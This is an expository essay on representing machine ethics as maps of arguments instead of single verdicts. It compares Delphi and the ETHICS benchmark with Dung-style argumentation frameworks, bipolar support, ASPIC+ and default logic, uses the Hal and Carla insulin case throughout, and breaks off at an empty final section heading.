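# Representing Ethics as Maps of Arguments Rather Than Verdicts

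## From moral verdicts to maps of moral arguments

An argument map is a diagram of a dispute. Its nodes are arguments, and its links show which arguments attack or support others. Lawyers and philosophers have long drawn such diagrams by hand, and computer scientists have studied them as mathematical objects since the 1990s. Some researchers now propose that machines should represent ethics with argument maps instead of verdicts. A verdict on an act is a single output, such as "wrong" or "permissible", given without the reasons that bear on it. A map of the same act would include the arguments on each side, the objections to them and the replies to those objections. It could include conflicting arguments because putting an argument on a map does not mean endorsing it.

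### Machines that return verdicts

The best-known verdict system is Delphi, which went online as a public demonstration in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can machines learn morality?*, 2021) built it by training a large language model on 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers had made about everyday situations. A user typed a short description of an act and got back a yes, a no or a phrase. Delphi returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. It matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on situations from the same collection that it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model, matched them 60.2% of the time.

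The bear examples show that Delphi's output did respond to considerations, such as the child's life. A consideration is a fact or principle that counts for or against an action without settling the matter alone. Delphi did not show users these considerations. Jiang and colleagues give the case of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where "it's wrong to lie" competes with "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones". A reader who sees only the verdict on that lie can't tell which norm prevailed, or whether the model drew on either.

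A year earlier, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) had introduced ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The researchers deliberately left out moral dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing. Several workers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples that caused too much disagreement. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a firefighter might have to do it.

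This design is sensible for a test that needs an answer key, but it removed most of the disagreement before the data reached any model. A high score is therefore not evidence of how a model handles contested cases. Parts of ETHICS do contain reasons. In one task, one person asks another to walk a dog, the other offers an excuse, and the model must label the excuse reasonable or unreasonable. A map would record such an excuse as an objection, but the task only labels it and includes no reply to it.

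### The objection to verdicts

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, rejected the whole task, however accurate the model. The training data pair a situation *s* with a person's judgment *j*, and training presumably minimizes −Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*), summed over all the pairs. They first argue that a model that does this perfectly only reproduces the spread of judgments that a poll of the same people would have produced at the same time. Yet people change their norms by arguing and by dissenting from what most of them used to accept, so an average of present opinion cannot replace the process that produces and revises it.

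Jiang and colleagues defended Delphi by arguing that it only describes what people think, and that hand-written principles would have forced scientists to impose their own values. Talat and colleagues reply that issuing a judgment is already prescribing. The defence works when the user is a researcher studying crowd opinion, but much less well when a member of the public types in something she has done and reads "it's wrong".

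Talat, Blix and colleagues had already argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that conflicting judgments are expected in a description of a population, but make a system that tells people what is right contradict itself. Such a system therefore has to discard the diversity that its builders wanted to preserve. For Delphi, for example, three crowdworkers assessed whether an answer was plausible and the majority decided the label, which kept no record of a lone dissent.

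Averaged moral judgments still reflect the people who made them. In *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) probed Delphi and linked its moral principles to those of the demographic groups that had annotated its data. According to Talat and colleagues, those annotators overwhelmingly identified as white and American where the source datasets recorded this information. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) goes further, arguing that no benchmark could measure whether a system "is" ethical. It recommends speaking of values instead, since the word makes people ask whose values they are.

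Reporting the split in opinion instead of a single verdict, say sixty people in a hundred against an act and forty for it, shows that people disagree but not why. Two people may both call an act wrong, one because it breaks a promise and the other because she believes it will hurt someone. If it turns out that nobody gets hurt, only the second has a reason to change her mind. A map of their arguments can show this difference. But Talat and colleagues were defending debate, so a machine-drawn map answers their objection only to the extent that people can add to it and contest what is there.

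### From scoring answers to scoring reasoning

Five years after Delphi, research on machine ethics still mostly treats moral reasoning as the prediction of labels, according to *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026). Exceptions include MoReBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model's written reasoning raises the considerations it should.

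De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried rewarding a model's arguments instead of its answers. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that, as encoded, none had a course of action that could satisfy both duties. A small open model then wrote eight arguments per prompt from an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs, and training favoured the winners. The model's choices became more consistent. On highly ambiguous test dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its choice in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after.

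The model's judgment did not improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Rewarding it for arguing well also made its prose read more like a verdict, with more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer words that introduce a reason or a concession, such as "because" and "even if".

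This result comes from one small model that was rewarded for one-sided essays, so it isn't evidence against maps, though it weakens the hope that a model that argues well in writing will also have good judgment. An essay can leave out an objection that would refute it. A map is meant to have a place for that objection, which makes the omission easier to notice.

### What a map contains

An argument here offers a reason for a conclusion. "The truth would hurt him, so you may lie" is an argument, and the hurt is the consideration it relies on. One argument attacks another by giving a reason to reject it, as "He will find out within a week and be hurt more" does in this case. An argument supports another by giving a reason to accept it, as "He took the last piece of bad news very hard" does. The argument map is the graph that these links form.

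One argument can attack another without defeating it. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* illustrates this with two people who disagree about income tax. One would raise it to promote equality, while the other would not, because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can grant that the other's argument has some force, but neither gives up their own, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. A bare map records this conflict without resolving it, so separate rules are needed to determine which arguments can be accepted together.

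How much of this a map needs depends on its purpose. A map for someone making a decision should give her the considerations she would otherwise miss, in a form short enough to read, and she can weigh them herself. A map that records a past debate should keep the arguments people made, including the bad ones, and roughly preserve the balance between the sides. Adding an argument that nobody made would be an error in such a record, though it might help the person making a decision.

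When a machine uses a map of moral arguments to make a decision, the map has to lead to an action. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot with a limited battery. It can resuscitate the patient in front of it or recharge so that it can save others later. A calculation of expected benefit may favour leaving. Baum and colleagues think that people would never trust a robot that left, and they want explicit principles, ranked by priority, to rule some options out. They propose using the same formal arguments to constrain the choice and to explain it afterwards. This avoids duplicating work, but the explanation has to be brief enough for a patient or nurse to follow, and the decision may depend on a minor argument that a brief explanation would omit.

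### Hal, Carla and the insulin

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through a case that several legal theorists had already discussed. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some soon. Carla keeps insulin in her house, which Hal does not have permission to enter. May he break in and take it, given that Carla will later need it herself?

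Jules Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie objected that Hal would be equally justified in taking it if he had no money, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie therefore concluded that Hal cannot have a duty to compensate her even when he is able to.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon wanted software agents to be able to reason about such a case for themselves. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that moral principles result from serious thought about particular situations rather than preceding it. Their map has thirteen arguments and two values, life and freedom, which they count separately for Hal and for Carla. Freedom here means having money. They find that if both people's interests weigh equally, Hal should take the insulin in every situation except the one where neither can afford a replacement, because one of them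 must then die. Hal also cannot know whether Carla has money when he decides. A single label on "taking another person's insulin" would not distinguish between these situations.

Four arguments are enough to show how such a map works:

| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal may take the insulin, because otherwise he will die. | life | B |
| B | Hal may not take it, because it is Carla's. | property | A |
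| C | Taking it endangers Carla's life. | life | A |
| D | Carla has a spare supply. | none (a fact) | C |

The four-argument graph is a simplification, closer to Bench-Capon's treatment of the case, which sets life against property, than to the version with thirteen arguments. Even in Bench-Capon's treatment, the counterpart of B is only that Hal must pay for what he takes. The counterpart of D belongs to a variant in which Carla is a pharmacist with plenty of stock, and it is a reply to the objection that another diabetic may depend on her. Bench-Capon adds a counterargument, that Hal cannot know how much she has. The four-argument graph leaves out compensation, Hal's poverty and his ignorance of Carla's stock, and it has only attacks, with no support links.

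If D is true, nothing attacks it, so C fails and D indirectly supports A. A and B still conflict, with Hal's life set against Carla's property. The graph shows this conflict but does not resolve it. A system that reads the graph and answers "permissible" must have taken a priority for life over property from outside the graph, because no node or arrow contains one. If D is false, C stands, and both A and C rest on the value of life. The label "life" does not specify whose life comes first, which is why Atkinson and Bench-Capon counted Hal's and Carla's lives separately.

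Whether maps of this kind could do better than verdicts depends on three questions. First, what must a map contain, both in each argument and in the rules that settle conflicts between arguments? Second, can language models build a map without losing or inventing arguments, and then base their answers on it rather than on something else? Third, can a map avoid a hidden ranking, meaning a priority among values that affects the result but is not stated anywhere in the map?

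## Working out which arguments can stand together

In the graph for Hal and Carla, two arguments attack each other and nothing else in the graph favours either one. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives the standard rules for reading such a graph. Dung wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One blames the other's government, because it refuses to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other's government a terrorist government, which would excuse his own side for refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins, because his last remark defeats the only reply to his original accusation.

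### Frameworks and admissible sets

Dung's argumentation framework is a pair, AF = (Args, Att). Args is a set of arguments. Att ⊆ Args × Args is the list of attacks, so (a, b) ∈ Att means that a attacks b. Nothing else about an argument enters the theory. For Hal and Carla:

Args = {A, B, C, D}
Att = {(A, B), (B, A), (C, A), (D, C)}

As before, A appeals to Hal's life, B to Carla's property and C to Carla's life, while D is her spare supply.

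A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member, that is, if there are no a, b ∈ S with (a, b) ∈ Att. The sets {A, D} and {B, C} are both conflict-free, since B and C attack A but not each other. This is a weak requirement, because someone who holds B and C has not contradicted herself but still has no answer to the fact that Carla has insulin to spare.

Dung therefore also requires defence. S defends an argument a if some member of S attacks each attacker of a, that is, if for every b with (b, a) ∈ Att there is some c ∈ S with (c, b) ∈ Att. An argument can defend itself, as A does against B. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members (S ⊆ F(S)). {A} is not admissible because C attacks A and A does not attack C. Adding D makes the set admissible because D attacks C. The admissible sets of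 the insulin graph are ∅, {B}, {D}, {A, D} and {B, D}. The empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend.

An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated rule, called a semantics. Dung defined four semantics.

| Extension | In words | In symbols | In the insulin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | an admissible set that contains everything it defends | S is conflict-free and S = F(S) | {D}, {A, D}, {B, D} |
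| Grounded | the smallest complete extension | the least S (under ⊆) with S = F(S) | {D} |
| Preferred | an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | S is maximal (under ⊆) among admissible sets | {A, D}, {B, D} |
| Stable | a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | S is conflict-free, and for every a ∉ S there is b ∈ S with (b, a) ∈ Att | {A, D}, {B, D} |

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. Some frameworks have no stable extension.

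### Building the grounded extension

To find the grounded extension of a finite graph, one first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. One then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new.

In the insulin graph, only D has no attacker, so the first round gives F(∅) = {D}. D attacks C, which removes one of the two threats to A, but it does not attack B, the other threat. It also does not attack A, the only threat to B. The second round therefore gives F({D}) = {D}, and the procedure stops.

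The quarrel about the two governments takes one more round. Nothing attacks the charge of terrorism, so it enters in the first round. That charge attacks the claim that the refusal is mutual. Since this claim was the only attacker of the original accusation, the accusation enters in the second round.

The set {D} omits A, B and C without showing that their status differs. Schulz's *On Stable Labellings and Odd-Length Cycles in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* uses labels that show the difference. An argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", and "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in". The remaining arguments are undecided. Here D is "in", and C is "out" because D, a fact, attacks it. A and B are undecided. No argument that is "in" attacks them, but a person who goes by the grounded extension still withholds judgement on them. She accepts one fact about Carla's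 supplies but reaches no moral conclusion about whether Hal may take the insulin.

### Two positions on the insulin

The preferred extensions, {A, D} and {B, D}, also take a position on whether Hal may take the insulin. Someone who holds {A, D} thinks that he may, and that Carla's spare supply answers the worry about her safety. Someone who holds {B, D} agrees about the spare supply but thinks that Hal may not take what is hers. Neither person contradicts herself, and each can answer every attack on her view. Adding B to the first set or A to the second would create a conflict. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon describes a preferred extension as a consistent position that can defend itself against all attacks.

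In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues apply this reading to ethics by treating different extensions as the horns of a moral dilemma. They want a system that "disentangles, rather than solve" the conflict, so that a person makes the choice.

A position can be coherent and defensible without being good, as an example from Dung's own paper shows. Three players can share two units of wealth if at least two of them cooperate, and a player alone gets nothing. One proposed division attacks another if some coalition could enforce the first and every member of that coalition would gain by it. Dung proved that the solutions of such games, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, are exactly the stable extensions. In one of these solutions, two players join forces and leave the third with less than his fair share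 of two thirds of a unit. This arrangement is unjust even though it has an answer to every rival proposal, and Dung himself compares it to an apartheid society.

### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

When a graph has several preferred extensions, a reasoner needs a policy for deciding which arguments to accept. Bench-Capon distinguishes two policies. A sceptical reasoner accepts an argument only if it belongs to every preferred extension, while a credulous reasoner accepts it if it belongs to at least one. In the insulin case, the sceptical reasoner accepts only D, the credulous reasoner accepts A, B and D, and neither accepts C.

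In *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson take the first status to mean that one must accept a claim as true, and the second to mean that the claim is at least tenable. They add that this reading does not suit many common kinds of argument. Credulous acceptance needs particular care because A and B are each tenable, but nobody can hold both. A machine that listed every credulously accepted argument would output both that Hal may take the insulin and that he may not.

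So far, sceptical acceptance and the grounded extension agree. Dung noted that they can differ, and a small addition to the insulin case shows why this matters for ethics. Let E be the argument that Hal can leave Carla out of it, and let T be the argument that he must contact her. E and T attack each other. Suppose A and B also attack E, because Carla needs to know that her stock is short if Hal takes the insulin, and he has to ask her for it if he may not take what is hers. The preferred extensions are now {A, D, T} and {B, D, T}. T belongs to both, so the sceptic accepts it. The grounded extension is still {D}, because only arguments already in it can defend a new one, and neither A nor B ever enters it.

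Here sceptical acceptance identifies a point on which two people agree, for different reasons, even though they still disagree about the insulin. A third person who is unsure about both A and B has not been given a reason for contacting Carla that she accepts.

Finding these answers can also be slow. For a graph without cycles, Bench-Capon gives a method whose number of steps grows in proportion to the number of attacks. For graphs in general, deciding whether some preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. This hardly matters for a map with four arguments, but it could for a record of a long public debate.

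### Three attacks in a circle

A and B attack each other, and this cycle of two produces two positions. A cycle of three behaves differently. Suppose there is one dose of insulin and a third diabetic, Dan. Hal's claim attacks Carla's, because he is in greater danger. Carla's claim attacks Dan's, because she paid for the dose. Dan's claim attacks Hal's, because Hal once used Dan's last dose and promised him the next one.

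Any two of these claims conflict, and none can defend itself alone. Hal's claim does not counterattack Dan's, and the other two also fail to counterattack the claims that attack them. The only admissible set is therefore the empty one. There is no stable extension, and the empty set is both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension, so even a credulous reasoner accepts none of the claims.

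Bench-Capon (2016), in *Dilemmas and paradoxes*, proposes reading cycles of even length as dilemmas and cycles of odd length as paradoxes. That fits a circle of statements that undermine one another, but it fits the three diabetics less well, since most people would say that each of them has a tenable claim. The one-way arrows treat one claim in each pair as defeating the other. Only one person can have the dose, so a mapmaker could just as well let each claim attack both of the others. The graph would then have three preferred extensions, one for each claimant. Dung's example of a three-way cycle is a love triangle, in which each person prefers someone who prefers the third. He attributed the lack of a stable extension to the awkwardness of the situation itself rather than to a fault in the framework.

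Whether such a cycle can be settled may also depend on a wider moral disagreement. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, give a graph in which two arguments attack each other and one of them also attacks a member of a three-cycle. In the case of the single dose, the two arguments could be "need justifies taking another person's medicine" and "nobody may take another person's medicine", with the second also attacking Hal's claim. Anyone who accepts the ban on taking medicine rejects Hal's claim, so Carla's claim stands and defeats Dan's. Anyone who accepts the argument from need is left with the cycle unsettled. Both positions are preferred extensions, but only the one with the ban is stable, so a system that accepted only stable extensions would leave out the other.

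A group can try to remove cycles by combining its members' preferences over the arguments into a collective order and deleting the attacks that go against it. In *Breaking the Cycle*, Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues (2024) used voting theory to study such procedures and obtained broad impossibility results.

### Adding support

Dung's framework contains only attacks, whereas people in a moral debate also back one another up. A bipolar framework adds a second kind of link: it is a triple (Args, Att, Sup), where (a, b) ∈ Sup means that a supports b. Support changes the outcome by creating further attacks:

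- a makes a supported attack on b if a supports some argument x, directly or through a chain of supports, and x attacks b;
- a makes an indirect attack on b if a attacks some argument x, and x supports b, directly or through a chain of supports.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex now call an indirect attack a "secondary attack". Dung used "indirect attack" for something else, a chain with an odd number of attacks. The definitions of conflict-free, defended and admissible sets still apply, with "attack" covering direct, supported and secondary attacks.

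Suppose that D, the claim that Carla has a spare supply, rests on the word of a neighbour. Let N be the argument "The neighbour saw a full box of insulin in her kitchen", and let M be the reply "The neighbour mistook a box of syringes for insulin". M attacks N. In a graph without support links, N is connected to nothing else, so M defeats N and nothing else changes. D still has no attacker, so the graph treats it as settled even though a participant has just called it into question, and Hal's case is as good as before. Once the map includes the support from N to D, M indirectly attacks D. D is defeated, so C is accepted and defeats A. The only preferred extension is now {B, C, M}, and Hal may not take the insulin.

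This result is right only if the neighbour's word is all that anyone has to go on. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex compare three meanings of support that researchers had proposed separately:

- Under necessary support, nobody can accept D without accepting N, so an attack on N does reach D.
- Under deductive support, accepting N commits a person to accepting D, but D may be true for other reasons, so M leaves it untouched. Attacks travel the other way: if someone opened Carla's refrigerator and found it empty, that would count against the neighbour's report too.
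- Under evidential support, some arguments stand on their own and every other argument needs a chain of support that begins with one of them.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex illustrate deductive support with a student whose honours degree supports her getting a scholarship. A bad mark rules out honours, but it does not rule out the scholarship if students with modest incomes can also get one. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex do not say which meaning of support is best, and they admit that treating support abstractly gives little guidance on the choice. A map of a moral debate therefore needs to state which meaning its support links have.

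A mapmaker could avoid support links altogether. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that a framework with necessary or deductive support can be translated into an equivalent one that has only attacks. In the insulin case, the mapmaker could draw an arrow straight from M to D and get the same extensions, but a reader would no longer see that M matters to D only because of what the neighbour reported.

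Another way is to combine the neighbour's report and D into one larger argument. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* discusses this choice for debates, where one person often supports an argument that someone else has made. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex preferred separate nodes there because it seems unnatural to describe the supporter as revising another speaker's argument. Separate nodes also suit real transcripts. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) represent European Parliament debates using a bipolar framework with numbers added. In one test of a summary, they ignore the numbers and check whether the same proposals are credulously acceptable in the summary as in the debate.

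### When the rules return a verdict

These rules preserve a map for some graphs and produce a verdict for others. The original insulin graph, which includes D, leaves two positions open. Without D, nothing attacks C, so C enters the grounded extension first. C attacks A and thereby defends B. The grounded extension becomes {B, C}, which is also the only preferred extension, and the verdict is that Hal may not take the insulin. This verdict doesn't depend on how the certainty of Hal's death compares with the size of the danger to Carla, because in Dung's framework an attack from an accepted argument always succeeds.

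Such single answers are common. Dung proved that a finite graph without cycles has exactly one extension, which is complete, grounded, preferred and stable. Bench-Capon proved that a finite graph in which no argument attacks itself can have several preferred extensions only if it contains a cycle of even length. The number of moral positions a graph yields therefore depends heavily on which arrows are drawn. A mapmaker who thought that ownership is no answer to a threat of death might leave out the arrow from B to A. The graph would then have no cycle, and its only extension would be {A, D}. A user who received only that set could not tell that the result depended on leaving out an arrow.

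The rules also accept any argument that goes unanswered. In the quarrel over the negotiations, the charge of terrorism is accepted because the exchange ends there, and the framework provides no way to check whether the charge is true. In the record of a real debate, an insult made in the closing minute could be accepted for the same reason.

Even so, a user who can see the whole graph is better off than one who gets a label, because she can find C, ask how great the danger to Carla really is, and add a reply. The claim that argumentation gives a map instead of a verdict is true of the graph, but it is true of the computed extensions only when the graph has more than one.

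### What an arrow leaves out

Dung's arguments have no content, so the graph cannot show why one argument attacks another. A retrospective published 25 years later under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, unintentionally shows how much this can hide. It uses the same graph, with four arguments and three stable extensions, for debates about vegetarianism, vaccination and the choice of a drug.

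In the drug debate, one argument for a new drug is that a recent trial found it more effective, and a second argument attacks the first on the ground that the trial had too little evidence. If the attack is sound, the trial no longer gives a reason to choose the new drug. In the debate about diet, one argument is that vegetarian diets can cause particular health problems, and a second attacks it on the ground that animals have rights. Animals may have rights even if the health problems are real, so the attack succeeds only for someone who puts the rights of animals above that risk to her health. The map shows both attacks with the same kind of arrow, although a better trial could settle only the first disagreement.

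According to the retrospective, researchers distinguish attacks on a conclusion from attacks on the step from reason to conclusion. Jackson, Luck and Black have tried to put moral content back into the nodes. *Modelling Moral Debate using Reason-based Abstract Argumentation Theory* combines abstract argumentation with philosopher John Broome's concept of a reason and applies the result to trolley problems.

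The abstraction is useful in ethics, though, because people with rival theories can share one graph. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may hold that A attacks B because a death is a worse result than a theft. A believer in natural rights may hold that A attacks B because a right to property lapses when someone's life depends on it. Both draw the same arrow, and neither has to adopt the other's vocabulary.

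That works as long as the participants agree about which arguments attack which. A consequentialist who regards property as only a useful convention may deny that B attacks A. To keep her and the believer in rights on one map, the mapmaker has to include every attack that any participant makes, even those that others consider worthless. Dung's rules then count each attack at full force, whatever the participants think of it. A shared map therefore needs arguments with enough content to show what each attack is aimed at, and some way for an attack to fail.

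## What a single moral argument has to contain

In Dung's theory, argument A is a point with arrows going in and out, but to object to it, someone has to know what it claims about Hal's situation, what taking the insulin would lead to, and why that would matter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore build arguments about what to do from a template, or argument scheme, with five parts. They adapted it from a scheme by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, splitting his single part for an action's goal into three: the situation the action produces, the features of that situation the person wants, and the value that makes those features worth wanting.

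| Part of the scheme | Argument A |
|---|---|
| Current circumstances | Hal has no insulin and will soon die without it. Carla has some in her house. |
| Action | Hal takes Carla's insulin. |
| New circumstances | Hal has insulin, and Carla has less or none. |
| Goal | Hal is alive. |
| Value | life (Hal's) |

A negative version of the scheme recommends an action because it avoids a situation that would damage a value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use this version for their counterpart of A, in which Hal should take the insulin to avoid dying. After constructing the arguments, they treat both versions alike.

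### Where the objections come from

An argument in this form creates only a presumption in favour of acting. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list sixteen critical questions with which an opponent can challenge its parts and the steps between them. An unfavourable answer to any question becomes an argument that attacks the original one. Five of the questions lead to these objections to A:

| Critical question | Objection |
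|---|---|
| Are the circumstances true? | Hal has a spare dose at work. |
| Does the action have the stated consequences? | Carla's insulin has expired and won't help him. |
| Is there another way to promote the value? | A pharmacy round the corner is open. |
| Does a side effect damage the same value? | Carla may die (argument C). |
| Does a side effect damage some other value? | Carla loses what is hers (argument B). |

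Other questions concern whether the action is possible or whether the value is legitimate. The questions also apply to objections. For example, C assumes that Carla has no other insulin, and an opponent who questions that assumption can raise D, that she has a spare supply.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a seventeenth question for actions that depend on someone else, which is whether that person will do what the action requires of them. One argument in their map is that Hal should take the insulin and Carla should buy a replacement. This works only if Carla buys one, and another argument is that she has a reason not to, because she would be left without money.

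The questions don't contain the facts of the case, however. Before researchers could simulate the case on a computer, they had to add details that would block spurious arguments. As first described, the case seemed to allow Hal to buy insulin instead of taking Carla's, so they recorded whether the chemist's shop was open. They also had to distinguish critical health from good health, because otherwise Carla could die after Hal had compensated her but before she could buy more insulin. A program of this kind can generate only the objections that its description of the world allows, so it would never generate the objection that Hal could call an ambulance unless somebody had included ambulances in that description.

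The scheme also suits some moral arguments better than others. None of the thirteen arguments in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's map is simply that the insulin belongs to Carla. The map's objections to taking it concern her death or her loss of money. A mapmaker can fit B into the scheme by listing the loss of her property as a bad result. But someone who believes in natural rights may hold that Hal wrongs Carla even if she never notices the missing dose, and for that person the resulting situation is irrelevant.

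### Premises, rules and three kinds of attack

ASPIC+ is a more general way to give arguments content, and its rules don't have to mention results or values. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) adapts it to a wide range of logics and allows preferences between arguments to determine which attacks succeed. The definitions below follow *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024).

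An ASPIC+ theory starts with a knowledge base, K, made up of axioms, which cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can. It also has strict and defeasible rules for drawing conclusions. If the premises of a strict rule (written →) are true, its conclusion must be true. A defeasible rule (written ⇒) gives only a presumption, which further information can remove. Prakken (2018) illustrates this with an argument from expert opinion, which relies on experts usually being right in their own field. In the example, a listener who learns that a man named Peter has political ambitions has to withdraw the conclusion.

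An argument is either a single item from K or a rule applied to the conclusions of earlier arguments, which become its subarguments. An attack on a subargument also counts as an attack on everything built from it. For example, if the neighbour's report is a subargument of D, the objection to her report also attacks D, with no need for a separate support link. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* recommends this form for evaluating debates.

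Now suppose that Hal once promised Carla never to touch her insulin. Two defeasible rules apply:

r₁: Hal promised not to take the insulin ⇒ Hal may not take it
r₂: Hal will die without the insulin ⇒ Hal may take it

There are three ways to attack the argument from the promise.

- An argument undermines it by contradicting one of its ordinary premises: "Hal never promised anything. Carla is thinking of her brother."
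- An argument rebuts it by contradicting a conclusion that it draws with a defeasible rule. The argument from Hal's death does this, since it concludes that he may take the insulin.
- An argument undercuts it by denying that the rule applies in this case: "Carla's brother held a knife to Hal's throat until he promised."

To make undercutting possible, ASPIC+ gives defeasible rules names and treats each name as a proposition that another argument can deny. The objection about the knife becomes a rule of its own:

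r₃: Someone forced Hal to promise ⇒ not r₁

Without the knife, the argument from the promise and the argument from Hal's death rebut each other. The graph has two preferred extensions, one in which Hal may take the insulin and one in which he may not, just as it did with A and B. Adding r₃ breaks the tie, because the argument from the knife attacks the argument from the promise and nothing attacks the argument from the knife. The grounded extension now contains the conclusion that Hal may take the insulin. It also contains the premise that he promised, because he did say the words and only the step from the promise to a duty has failed.

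Neither promise stops Hal from taking Carla's insulin while he needs it, but the two would differ if a pharmacy opened and could supply him. An ordinary promise would bind him again, because the argument against keeping it depended on his need. A promise made at knifepoint would still give him no reason to leave her insulin alone.

Preferences also affect the two cases differently. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) explain in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* that a rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if the attacker ranks below its target, whereas an undercut succeeds regardless of rank. If the fact that a promise was forced undercuts the argument for keeping it, nobody has to weigh that promise against a life, or even against a minor convenience.

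A mapmaker can settle a moral question just by choosing whether a rule is strict or defeasible. If r₁ were strict, the argument from the promise would rebut the argument from Hal's death, but under these definitions the argument from Hal's death could not rebut it in return. Hal could then justify taking the insulin only by showing that he had never promised. Changing ⇒ to → turns "promises normally bind" into "promises bind whatever the consequences", and the change is easy to miss in a long list of rules.

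### Reasons that lose but still count

Undercutting lets a map handle exceptions such as the forced promise. A moral representation also has to keep outweighed reasons, record whose reason each one is, and let the same fact count differently in different contexts.

The philosopher John Broome defines a reason by its role in explaining what someone ought to do. In some of these explanations, facts that favour the act are weighed against facts that oppose it. A fact that is outweighed is still a reason, which philosophers call a pro tanto reason. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Even if the person at the switch ought to divert it, the one death counts against doing so, and an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.

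Jackson and colleagues built their 2023 model of a trolley debate on this concept. Because no universal criteria exist for assessing moral reasoning, they defined a game that involves people's own moral judgements. The debate shows that an extended form of abstract argumentation can express reasons in Broome's sense, but not whether the game improves anyone's judgement.

Dung's original rules don't keep the losing reason. Someone who accepts {A, D} has rejected B, even if she regrets taking what belongs to Carla. ASPIC+ keeps more, but its extensions don't show whether Hal's danger outweighs his promise or the knife voids it. In both cases, the accepted arguments include the premise that he promised and exclude the conclusion that he may not take the insulin. To tell the cases apart, a reader has to check whether the attack is a rebuttal or an undercut.

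A mapmaker could solve this by weakening the conclusion of r₁ to "Hal has a reason not to take the insulin" and leaving the final decision to another rule. Hal's danger does not contradict this weaker conclusion, so the conclusion stays in the extension. The argument from the knife would still undercut the argument for it.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon preserve reasons that lose by drawing the attack arrow in only one direction. In the situation where neither person has money, their argument from Carla's death attacks the argument for taking the insulin, but not the reverse. If someone ranks Hal's life above Carla's, the attack fails and both arguments belong to the same extension. They call the argument from Carla's death "ineffective" because it doesn't affect what Hal should do, even though no argument counters it.

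John Horty's theory of default rules represents the losing reason more explicitly. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a paper on artificial moral agents, defines a default theory as a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W is a set of facts, D is a set of default rules and < ranks some rules above others. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the premise of a default rule can serve as a pro tanto reason for the obligation in its conclusion. In the insulin case, W contains Hal's danger and Carla's ownership. One rule leads from Hal's danger to an obligation to take the insulin, and another leads from Carla's ownership to an obligation to leave it. If the first rule ranks higher, Hal ought to take the insulin. Carla's ownership remains a reason against taking the insulin, because it is still a fact in W and the premise of a rule.

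If neither rule ranks higher, the theory has two extensions with opposite conclusions, and Horty offers two ways to derive an obligation from them. The first requires every extension to contain the conclusion, so Hal has no obligation either way. The second requires only one extension to contain it, so Hal both ought to take the insulin and ought not to. The second way represents a moral dilemma but gives him no instruction he can follow.

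### Whose reason it is

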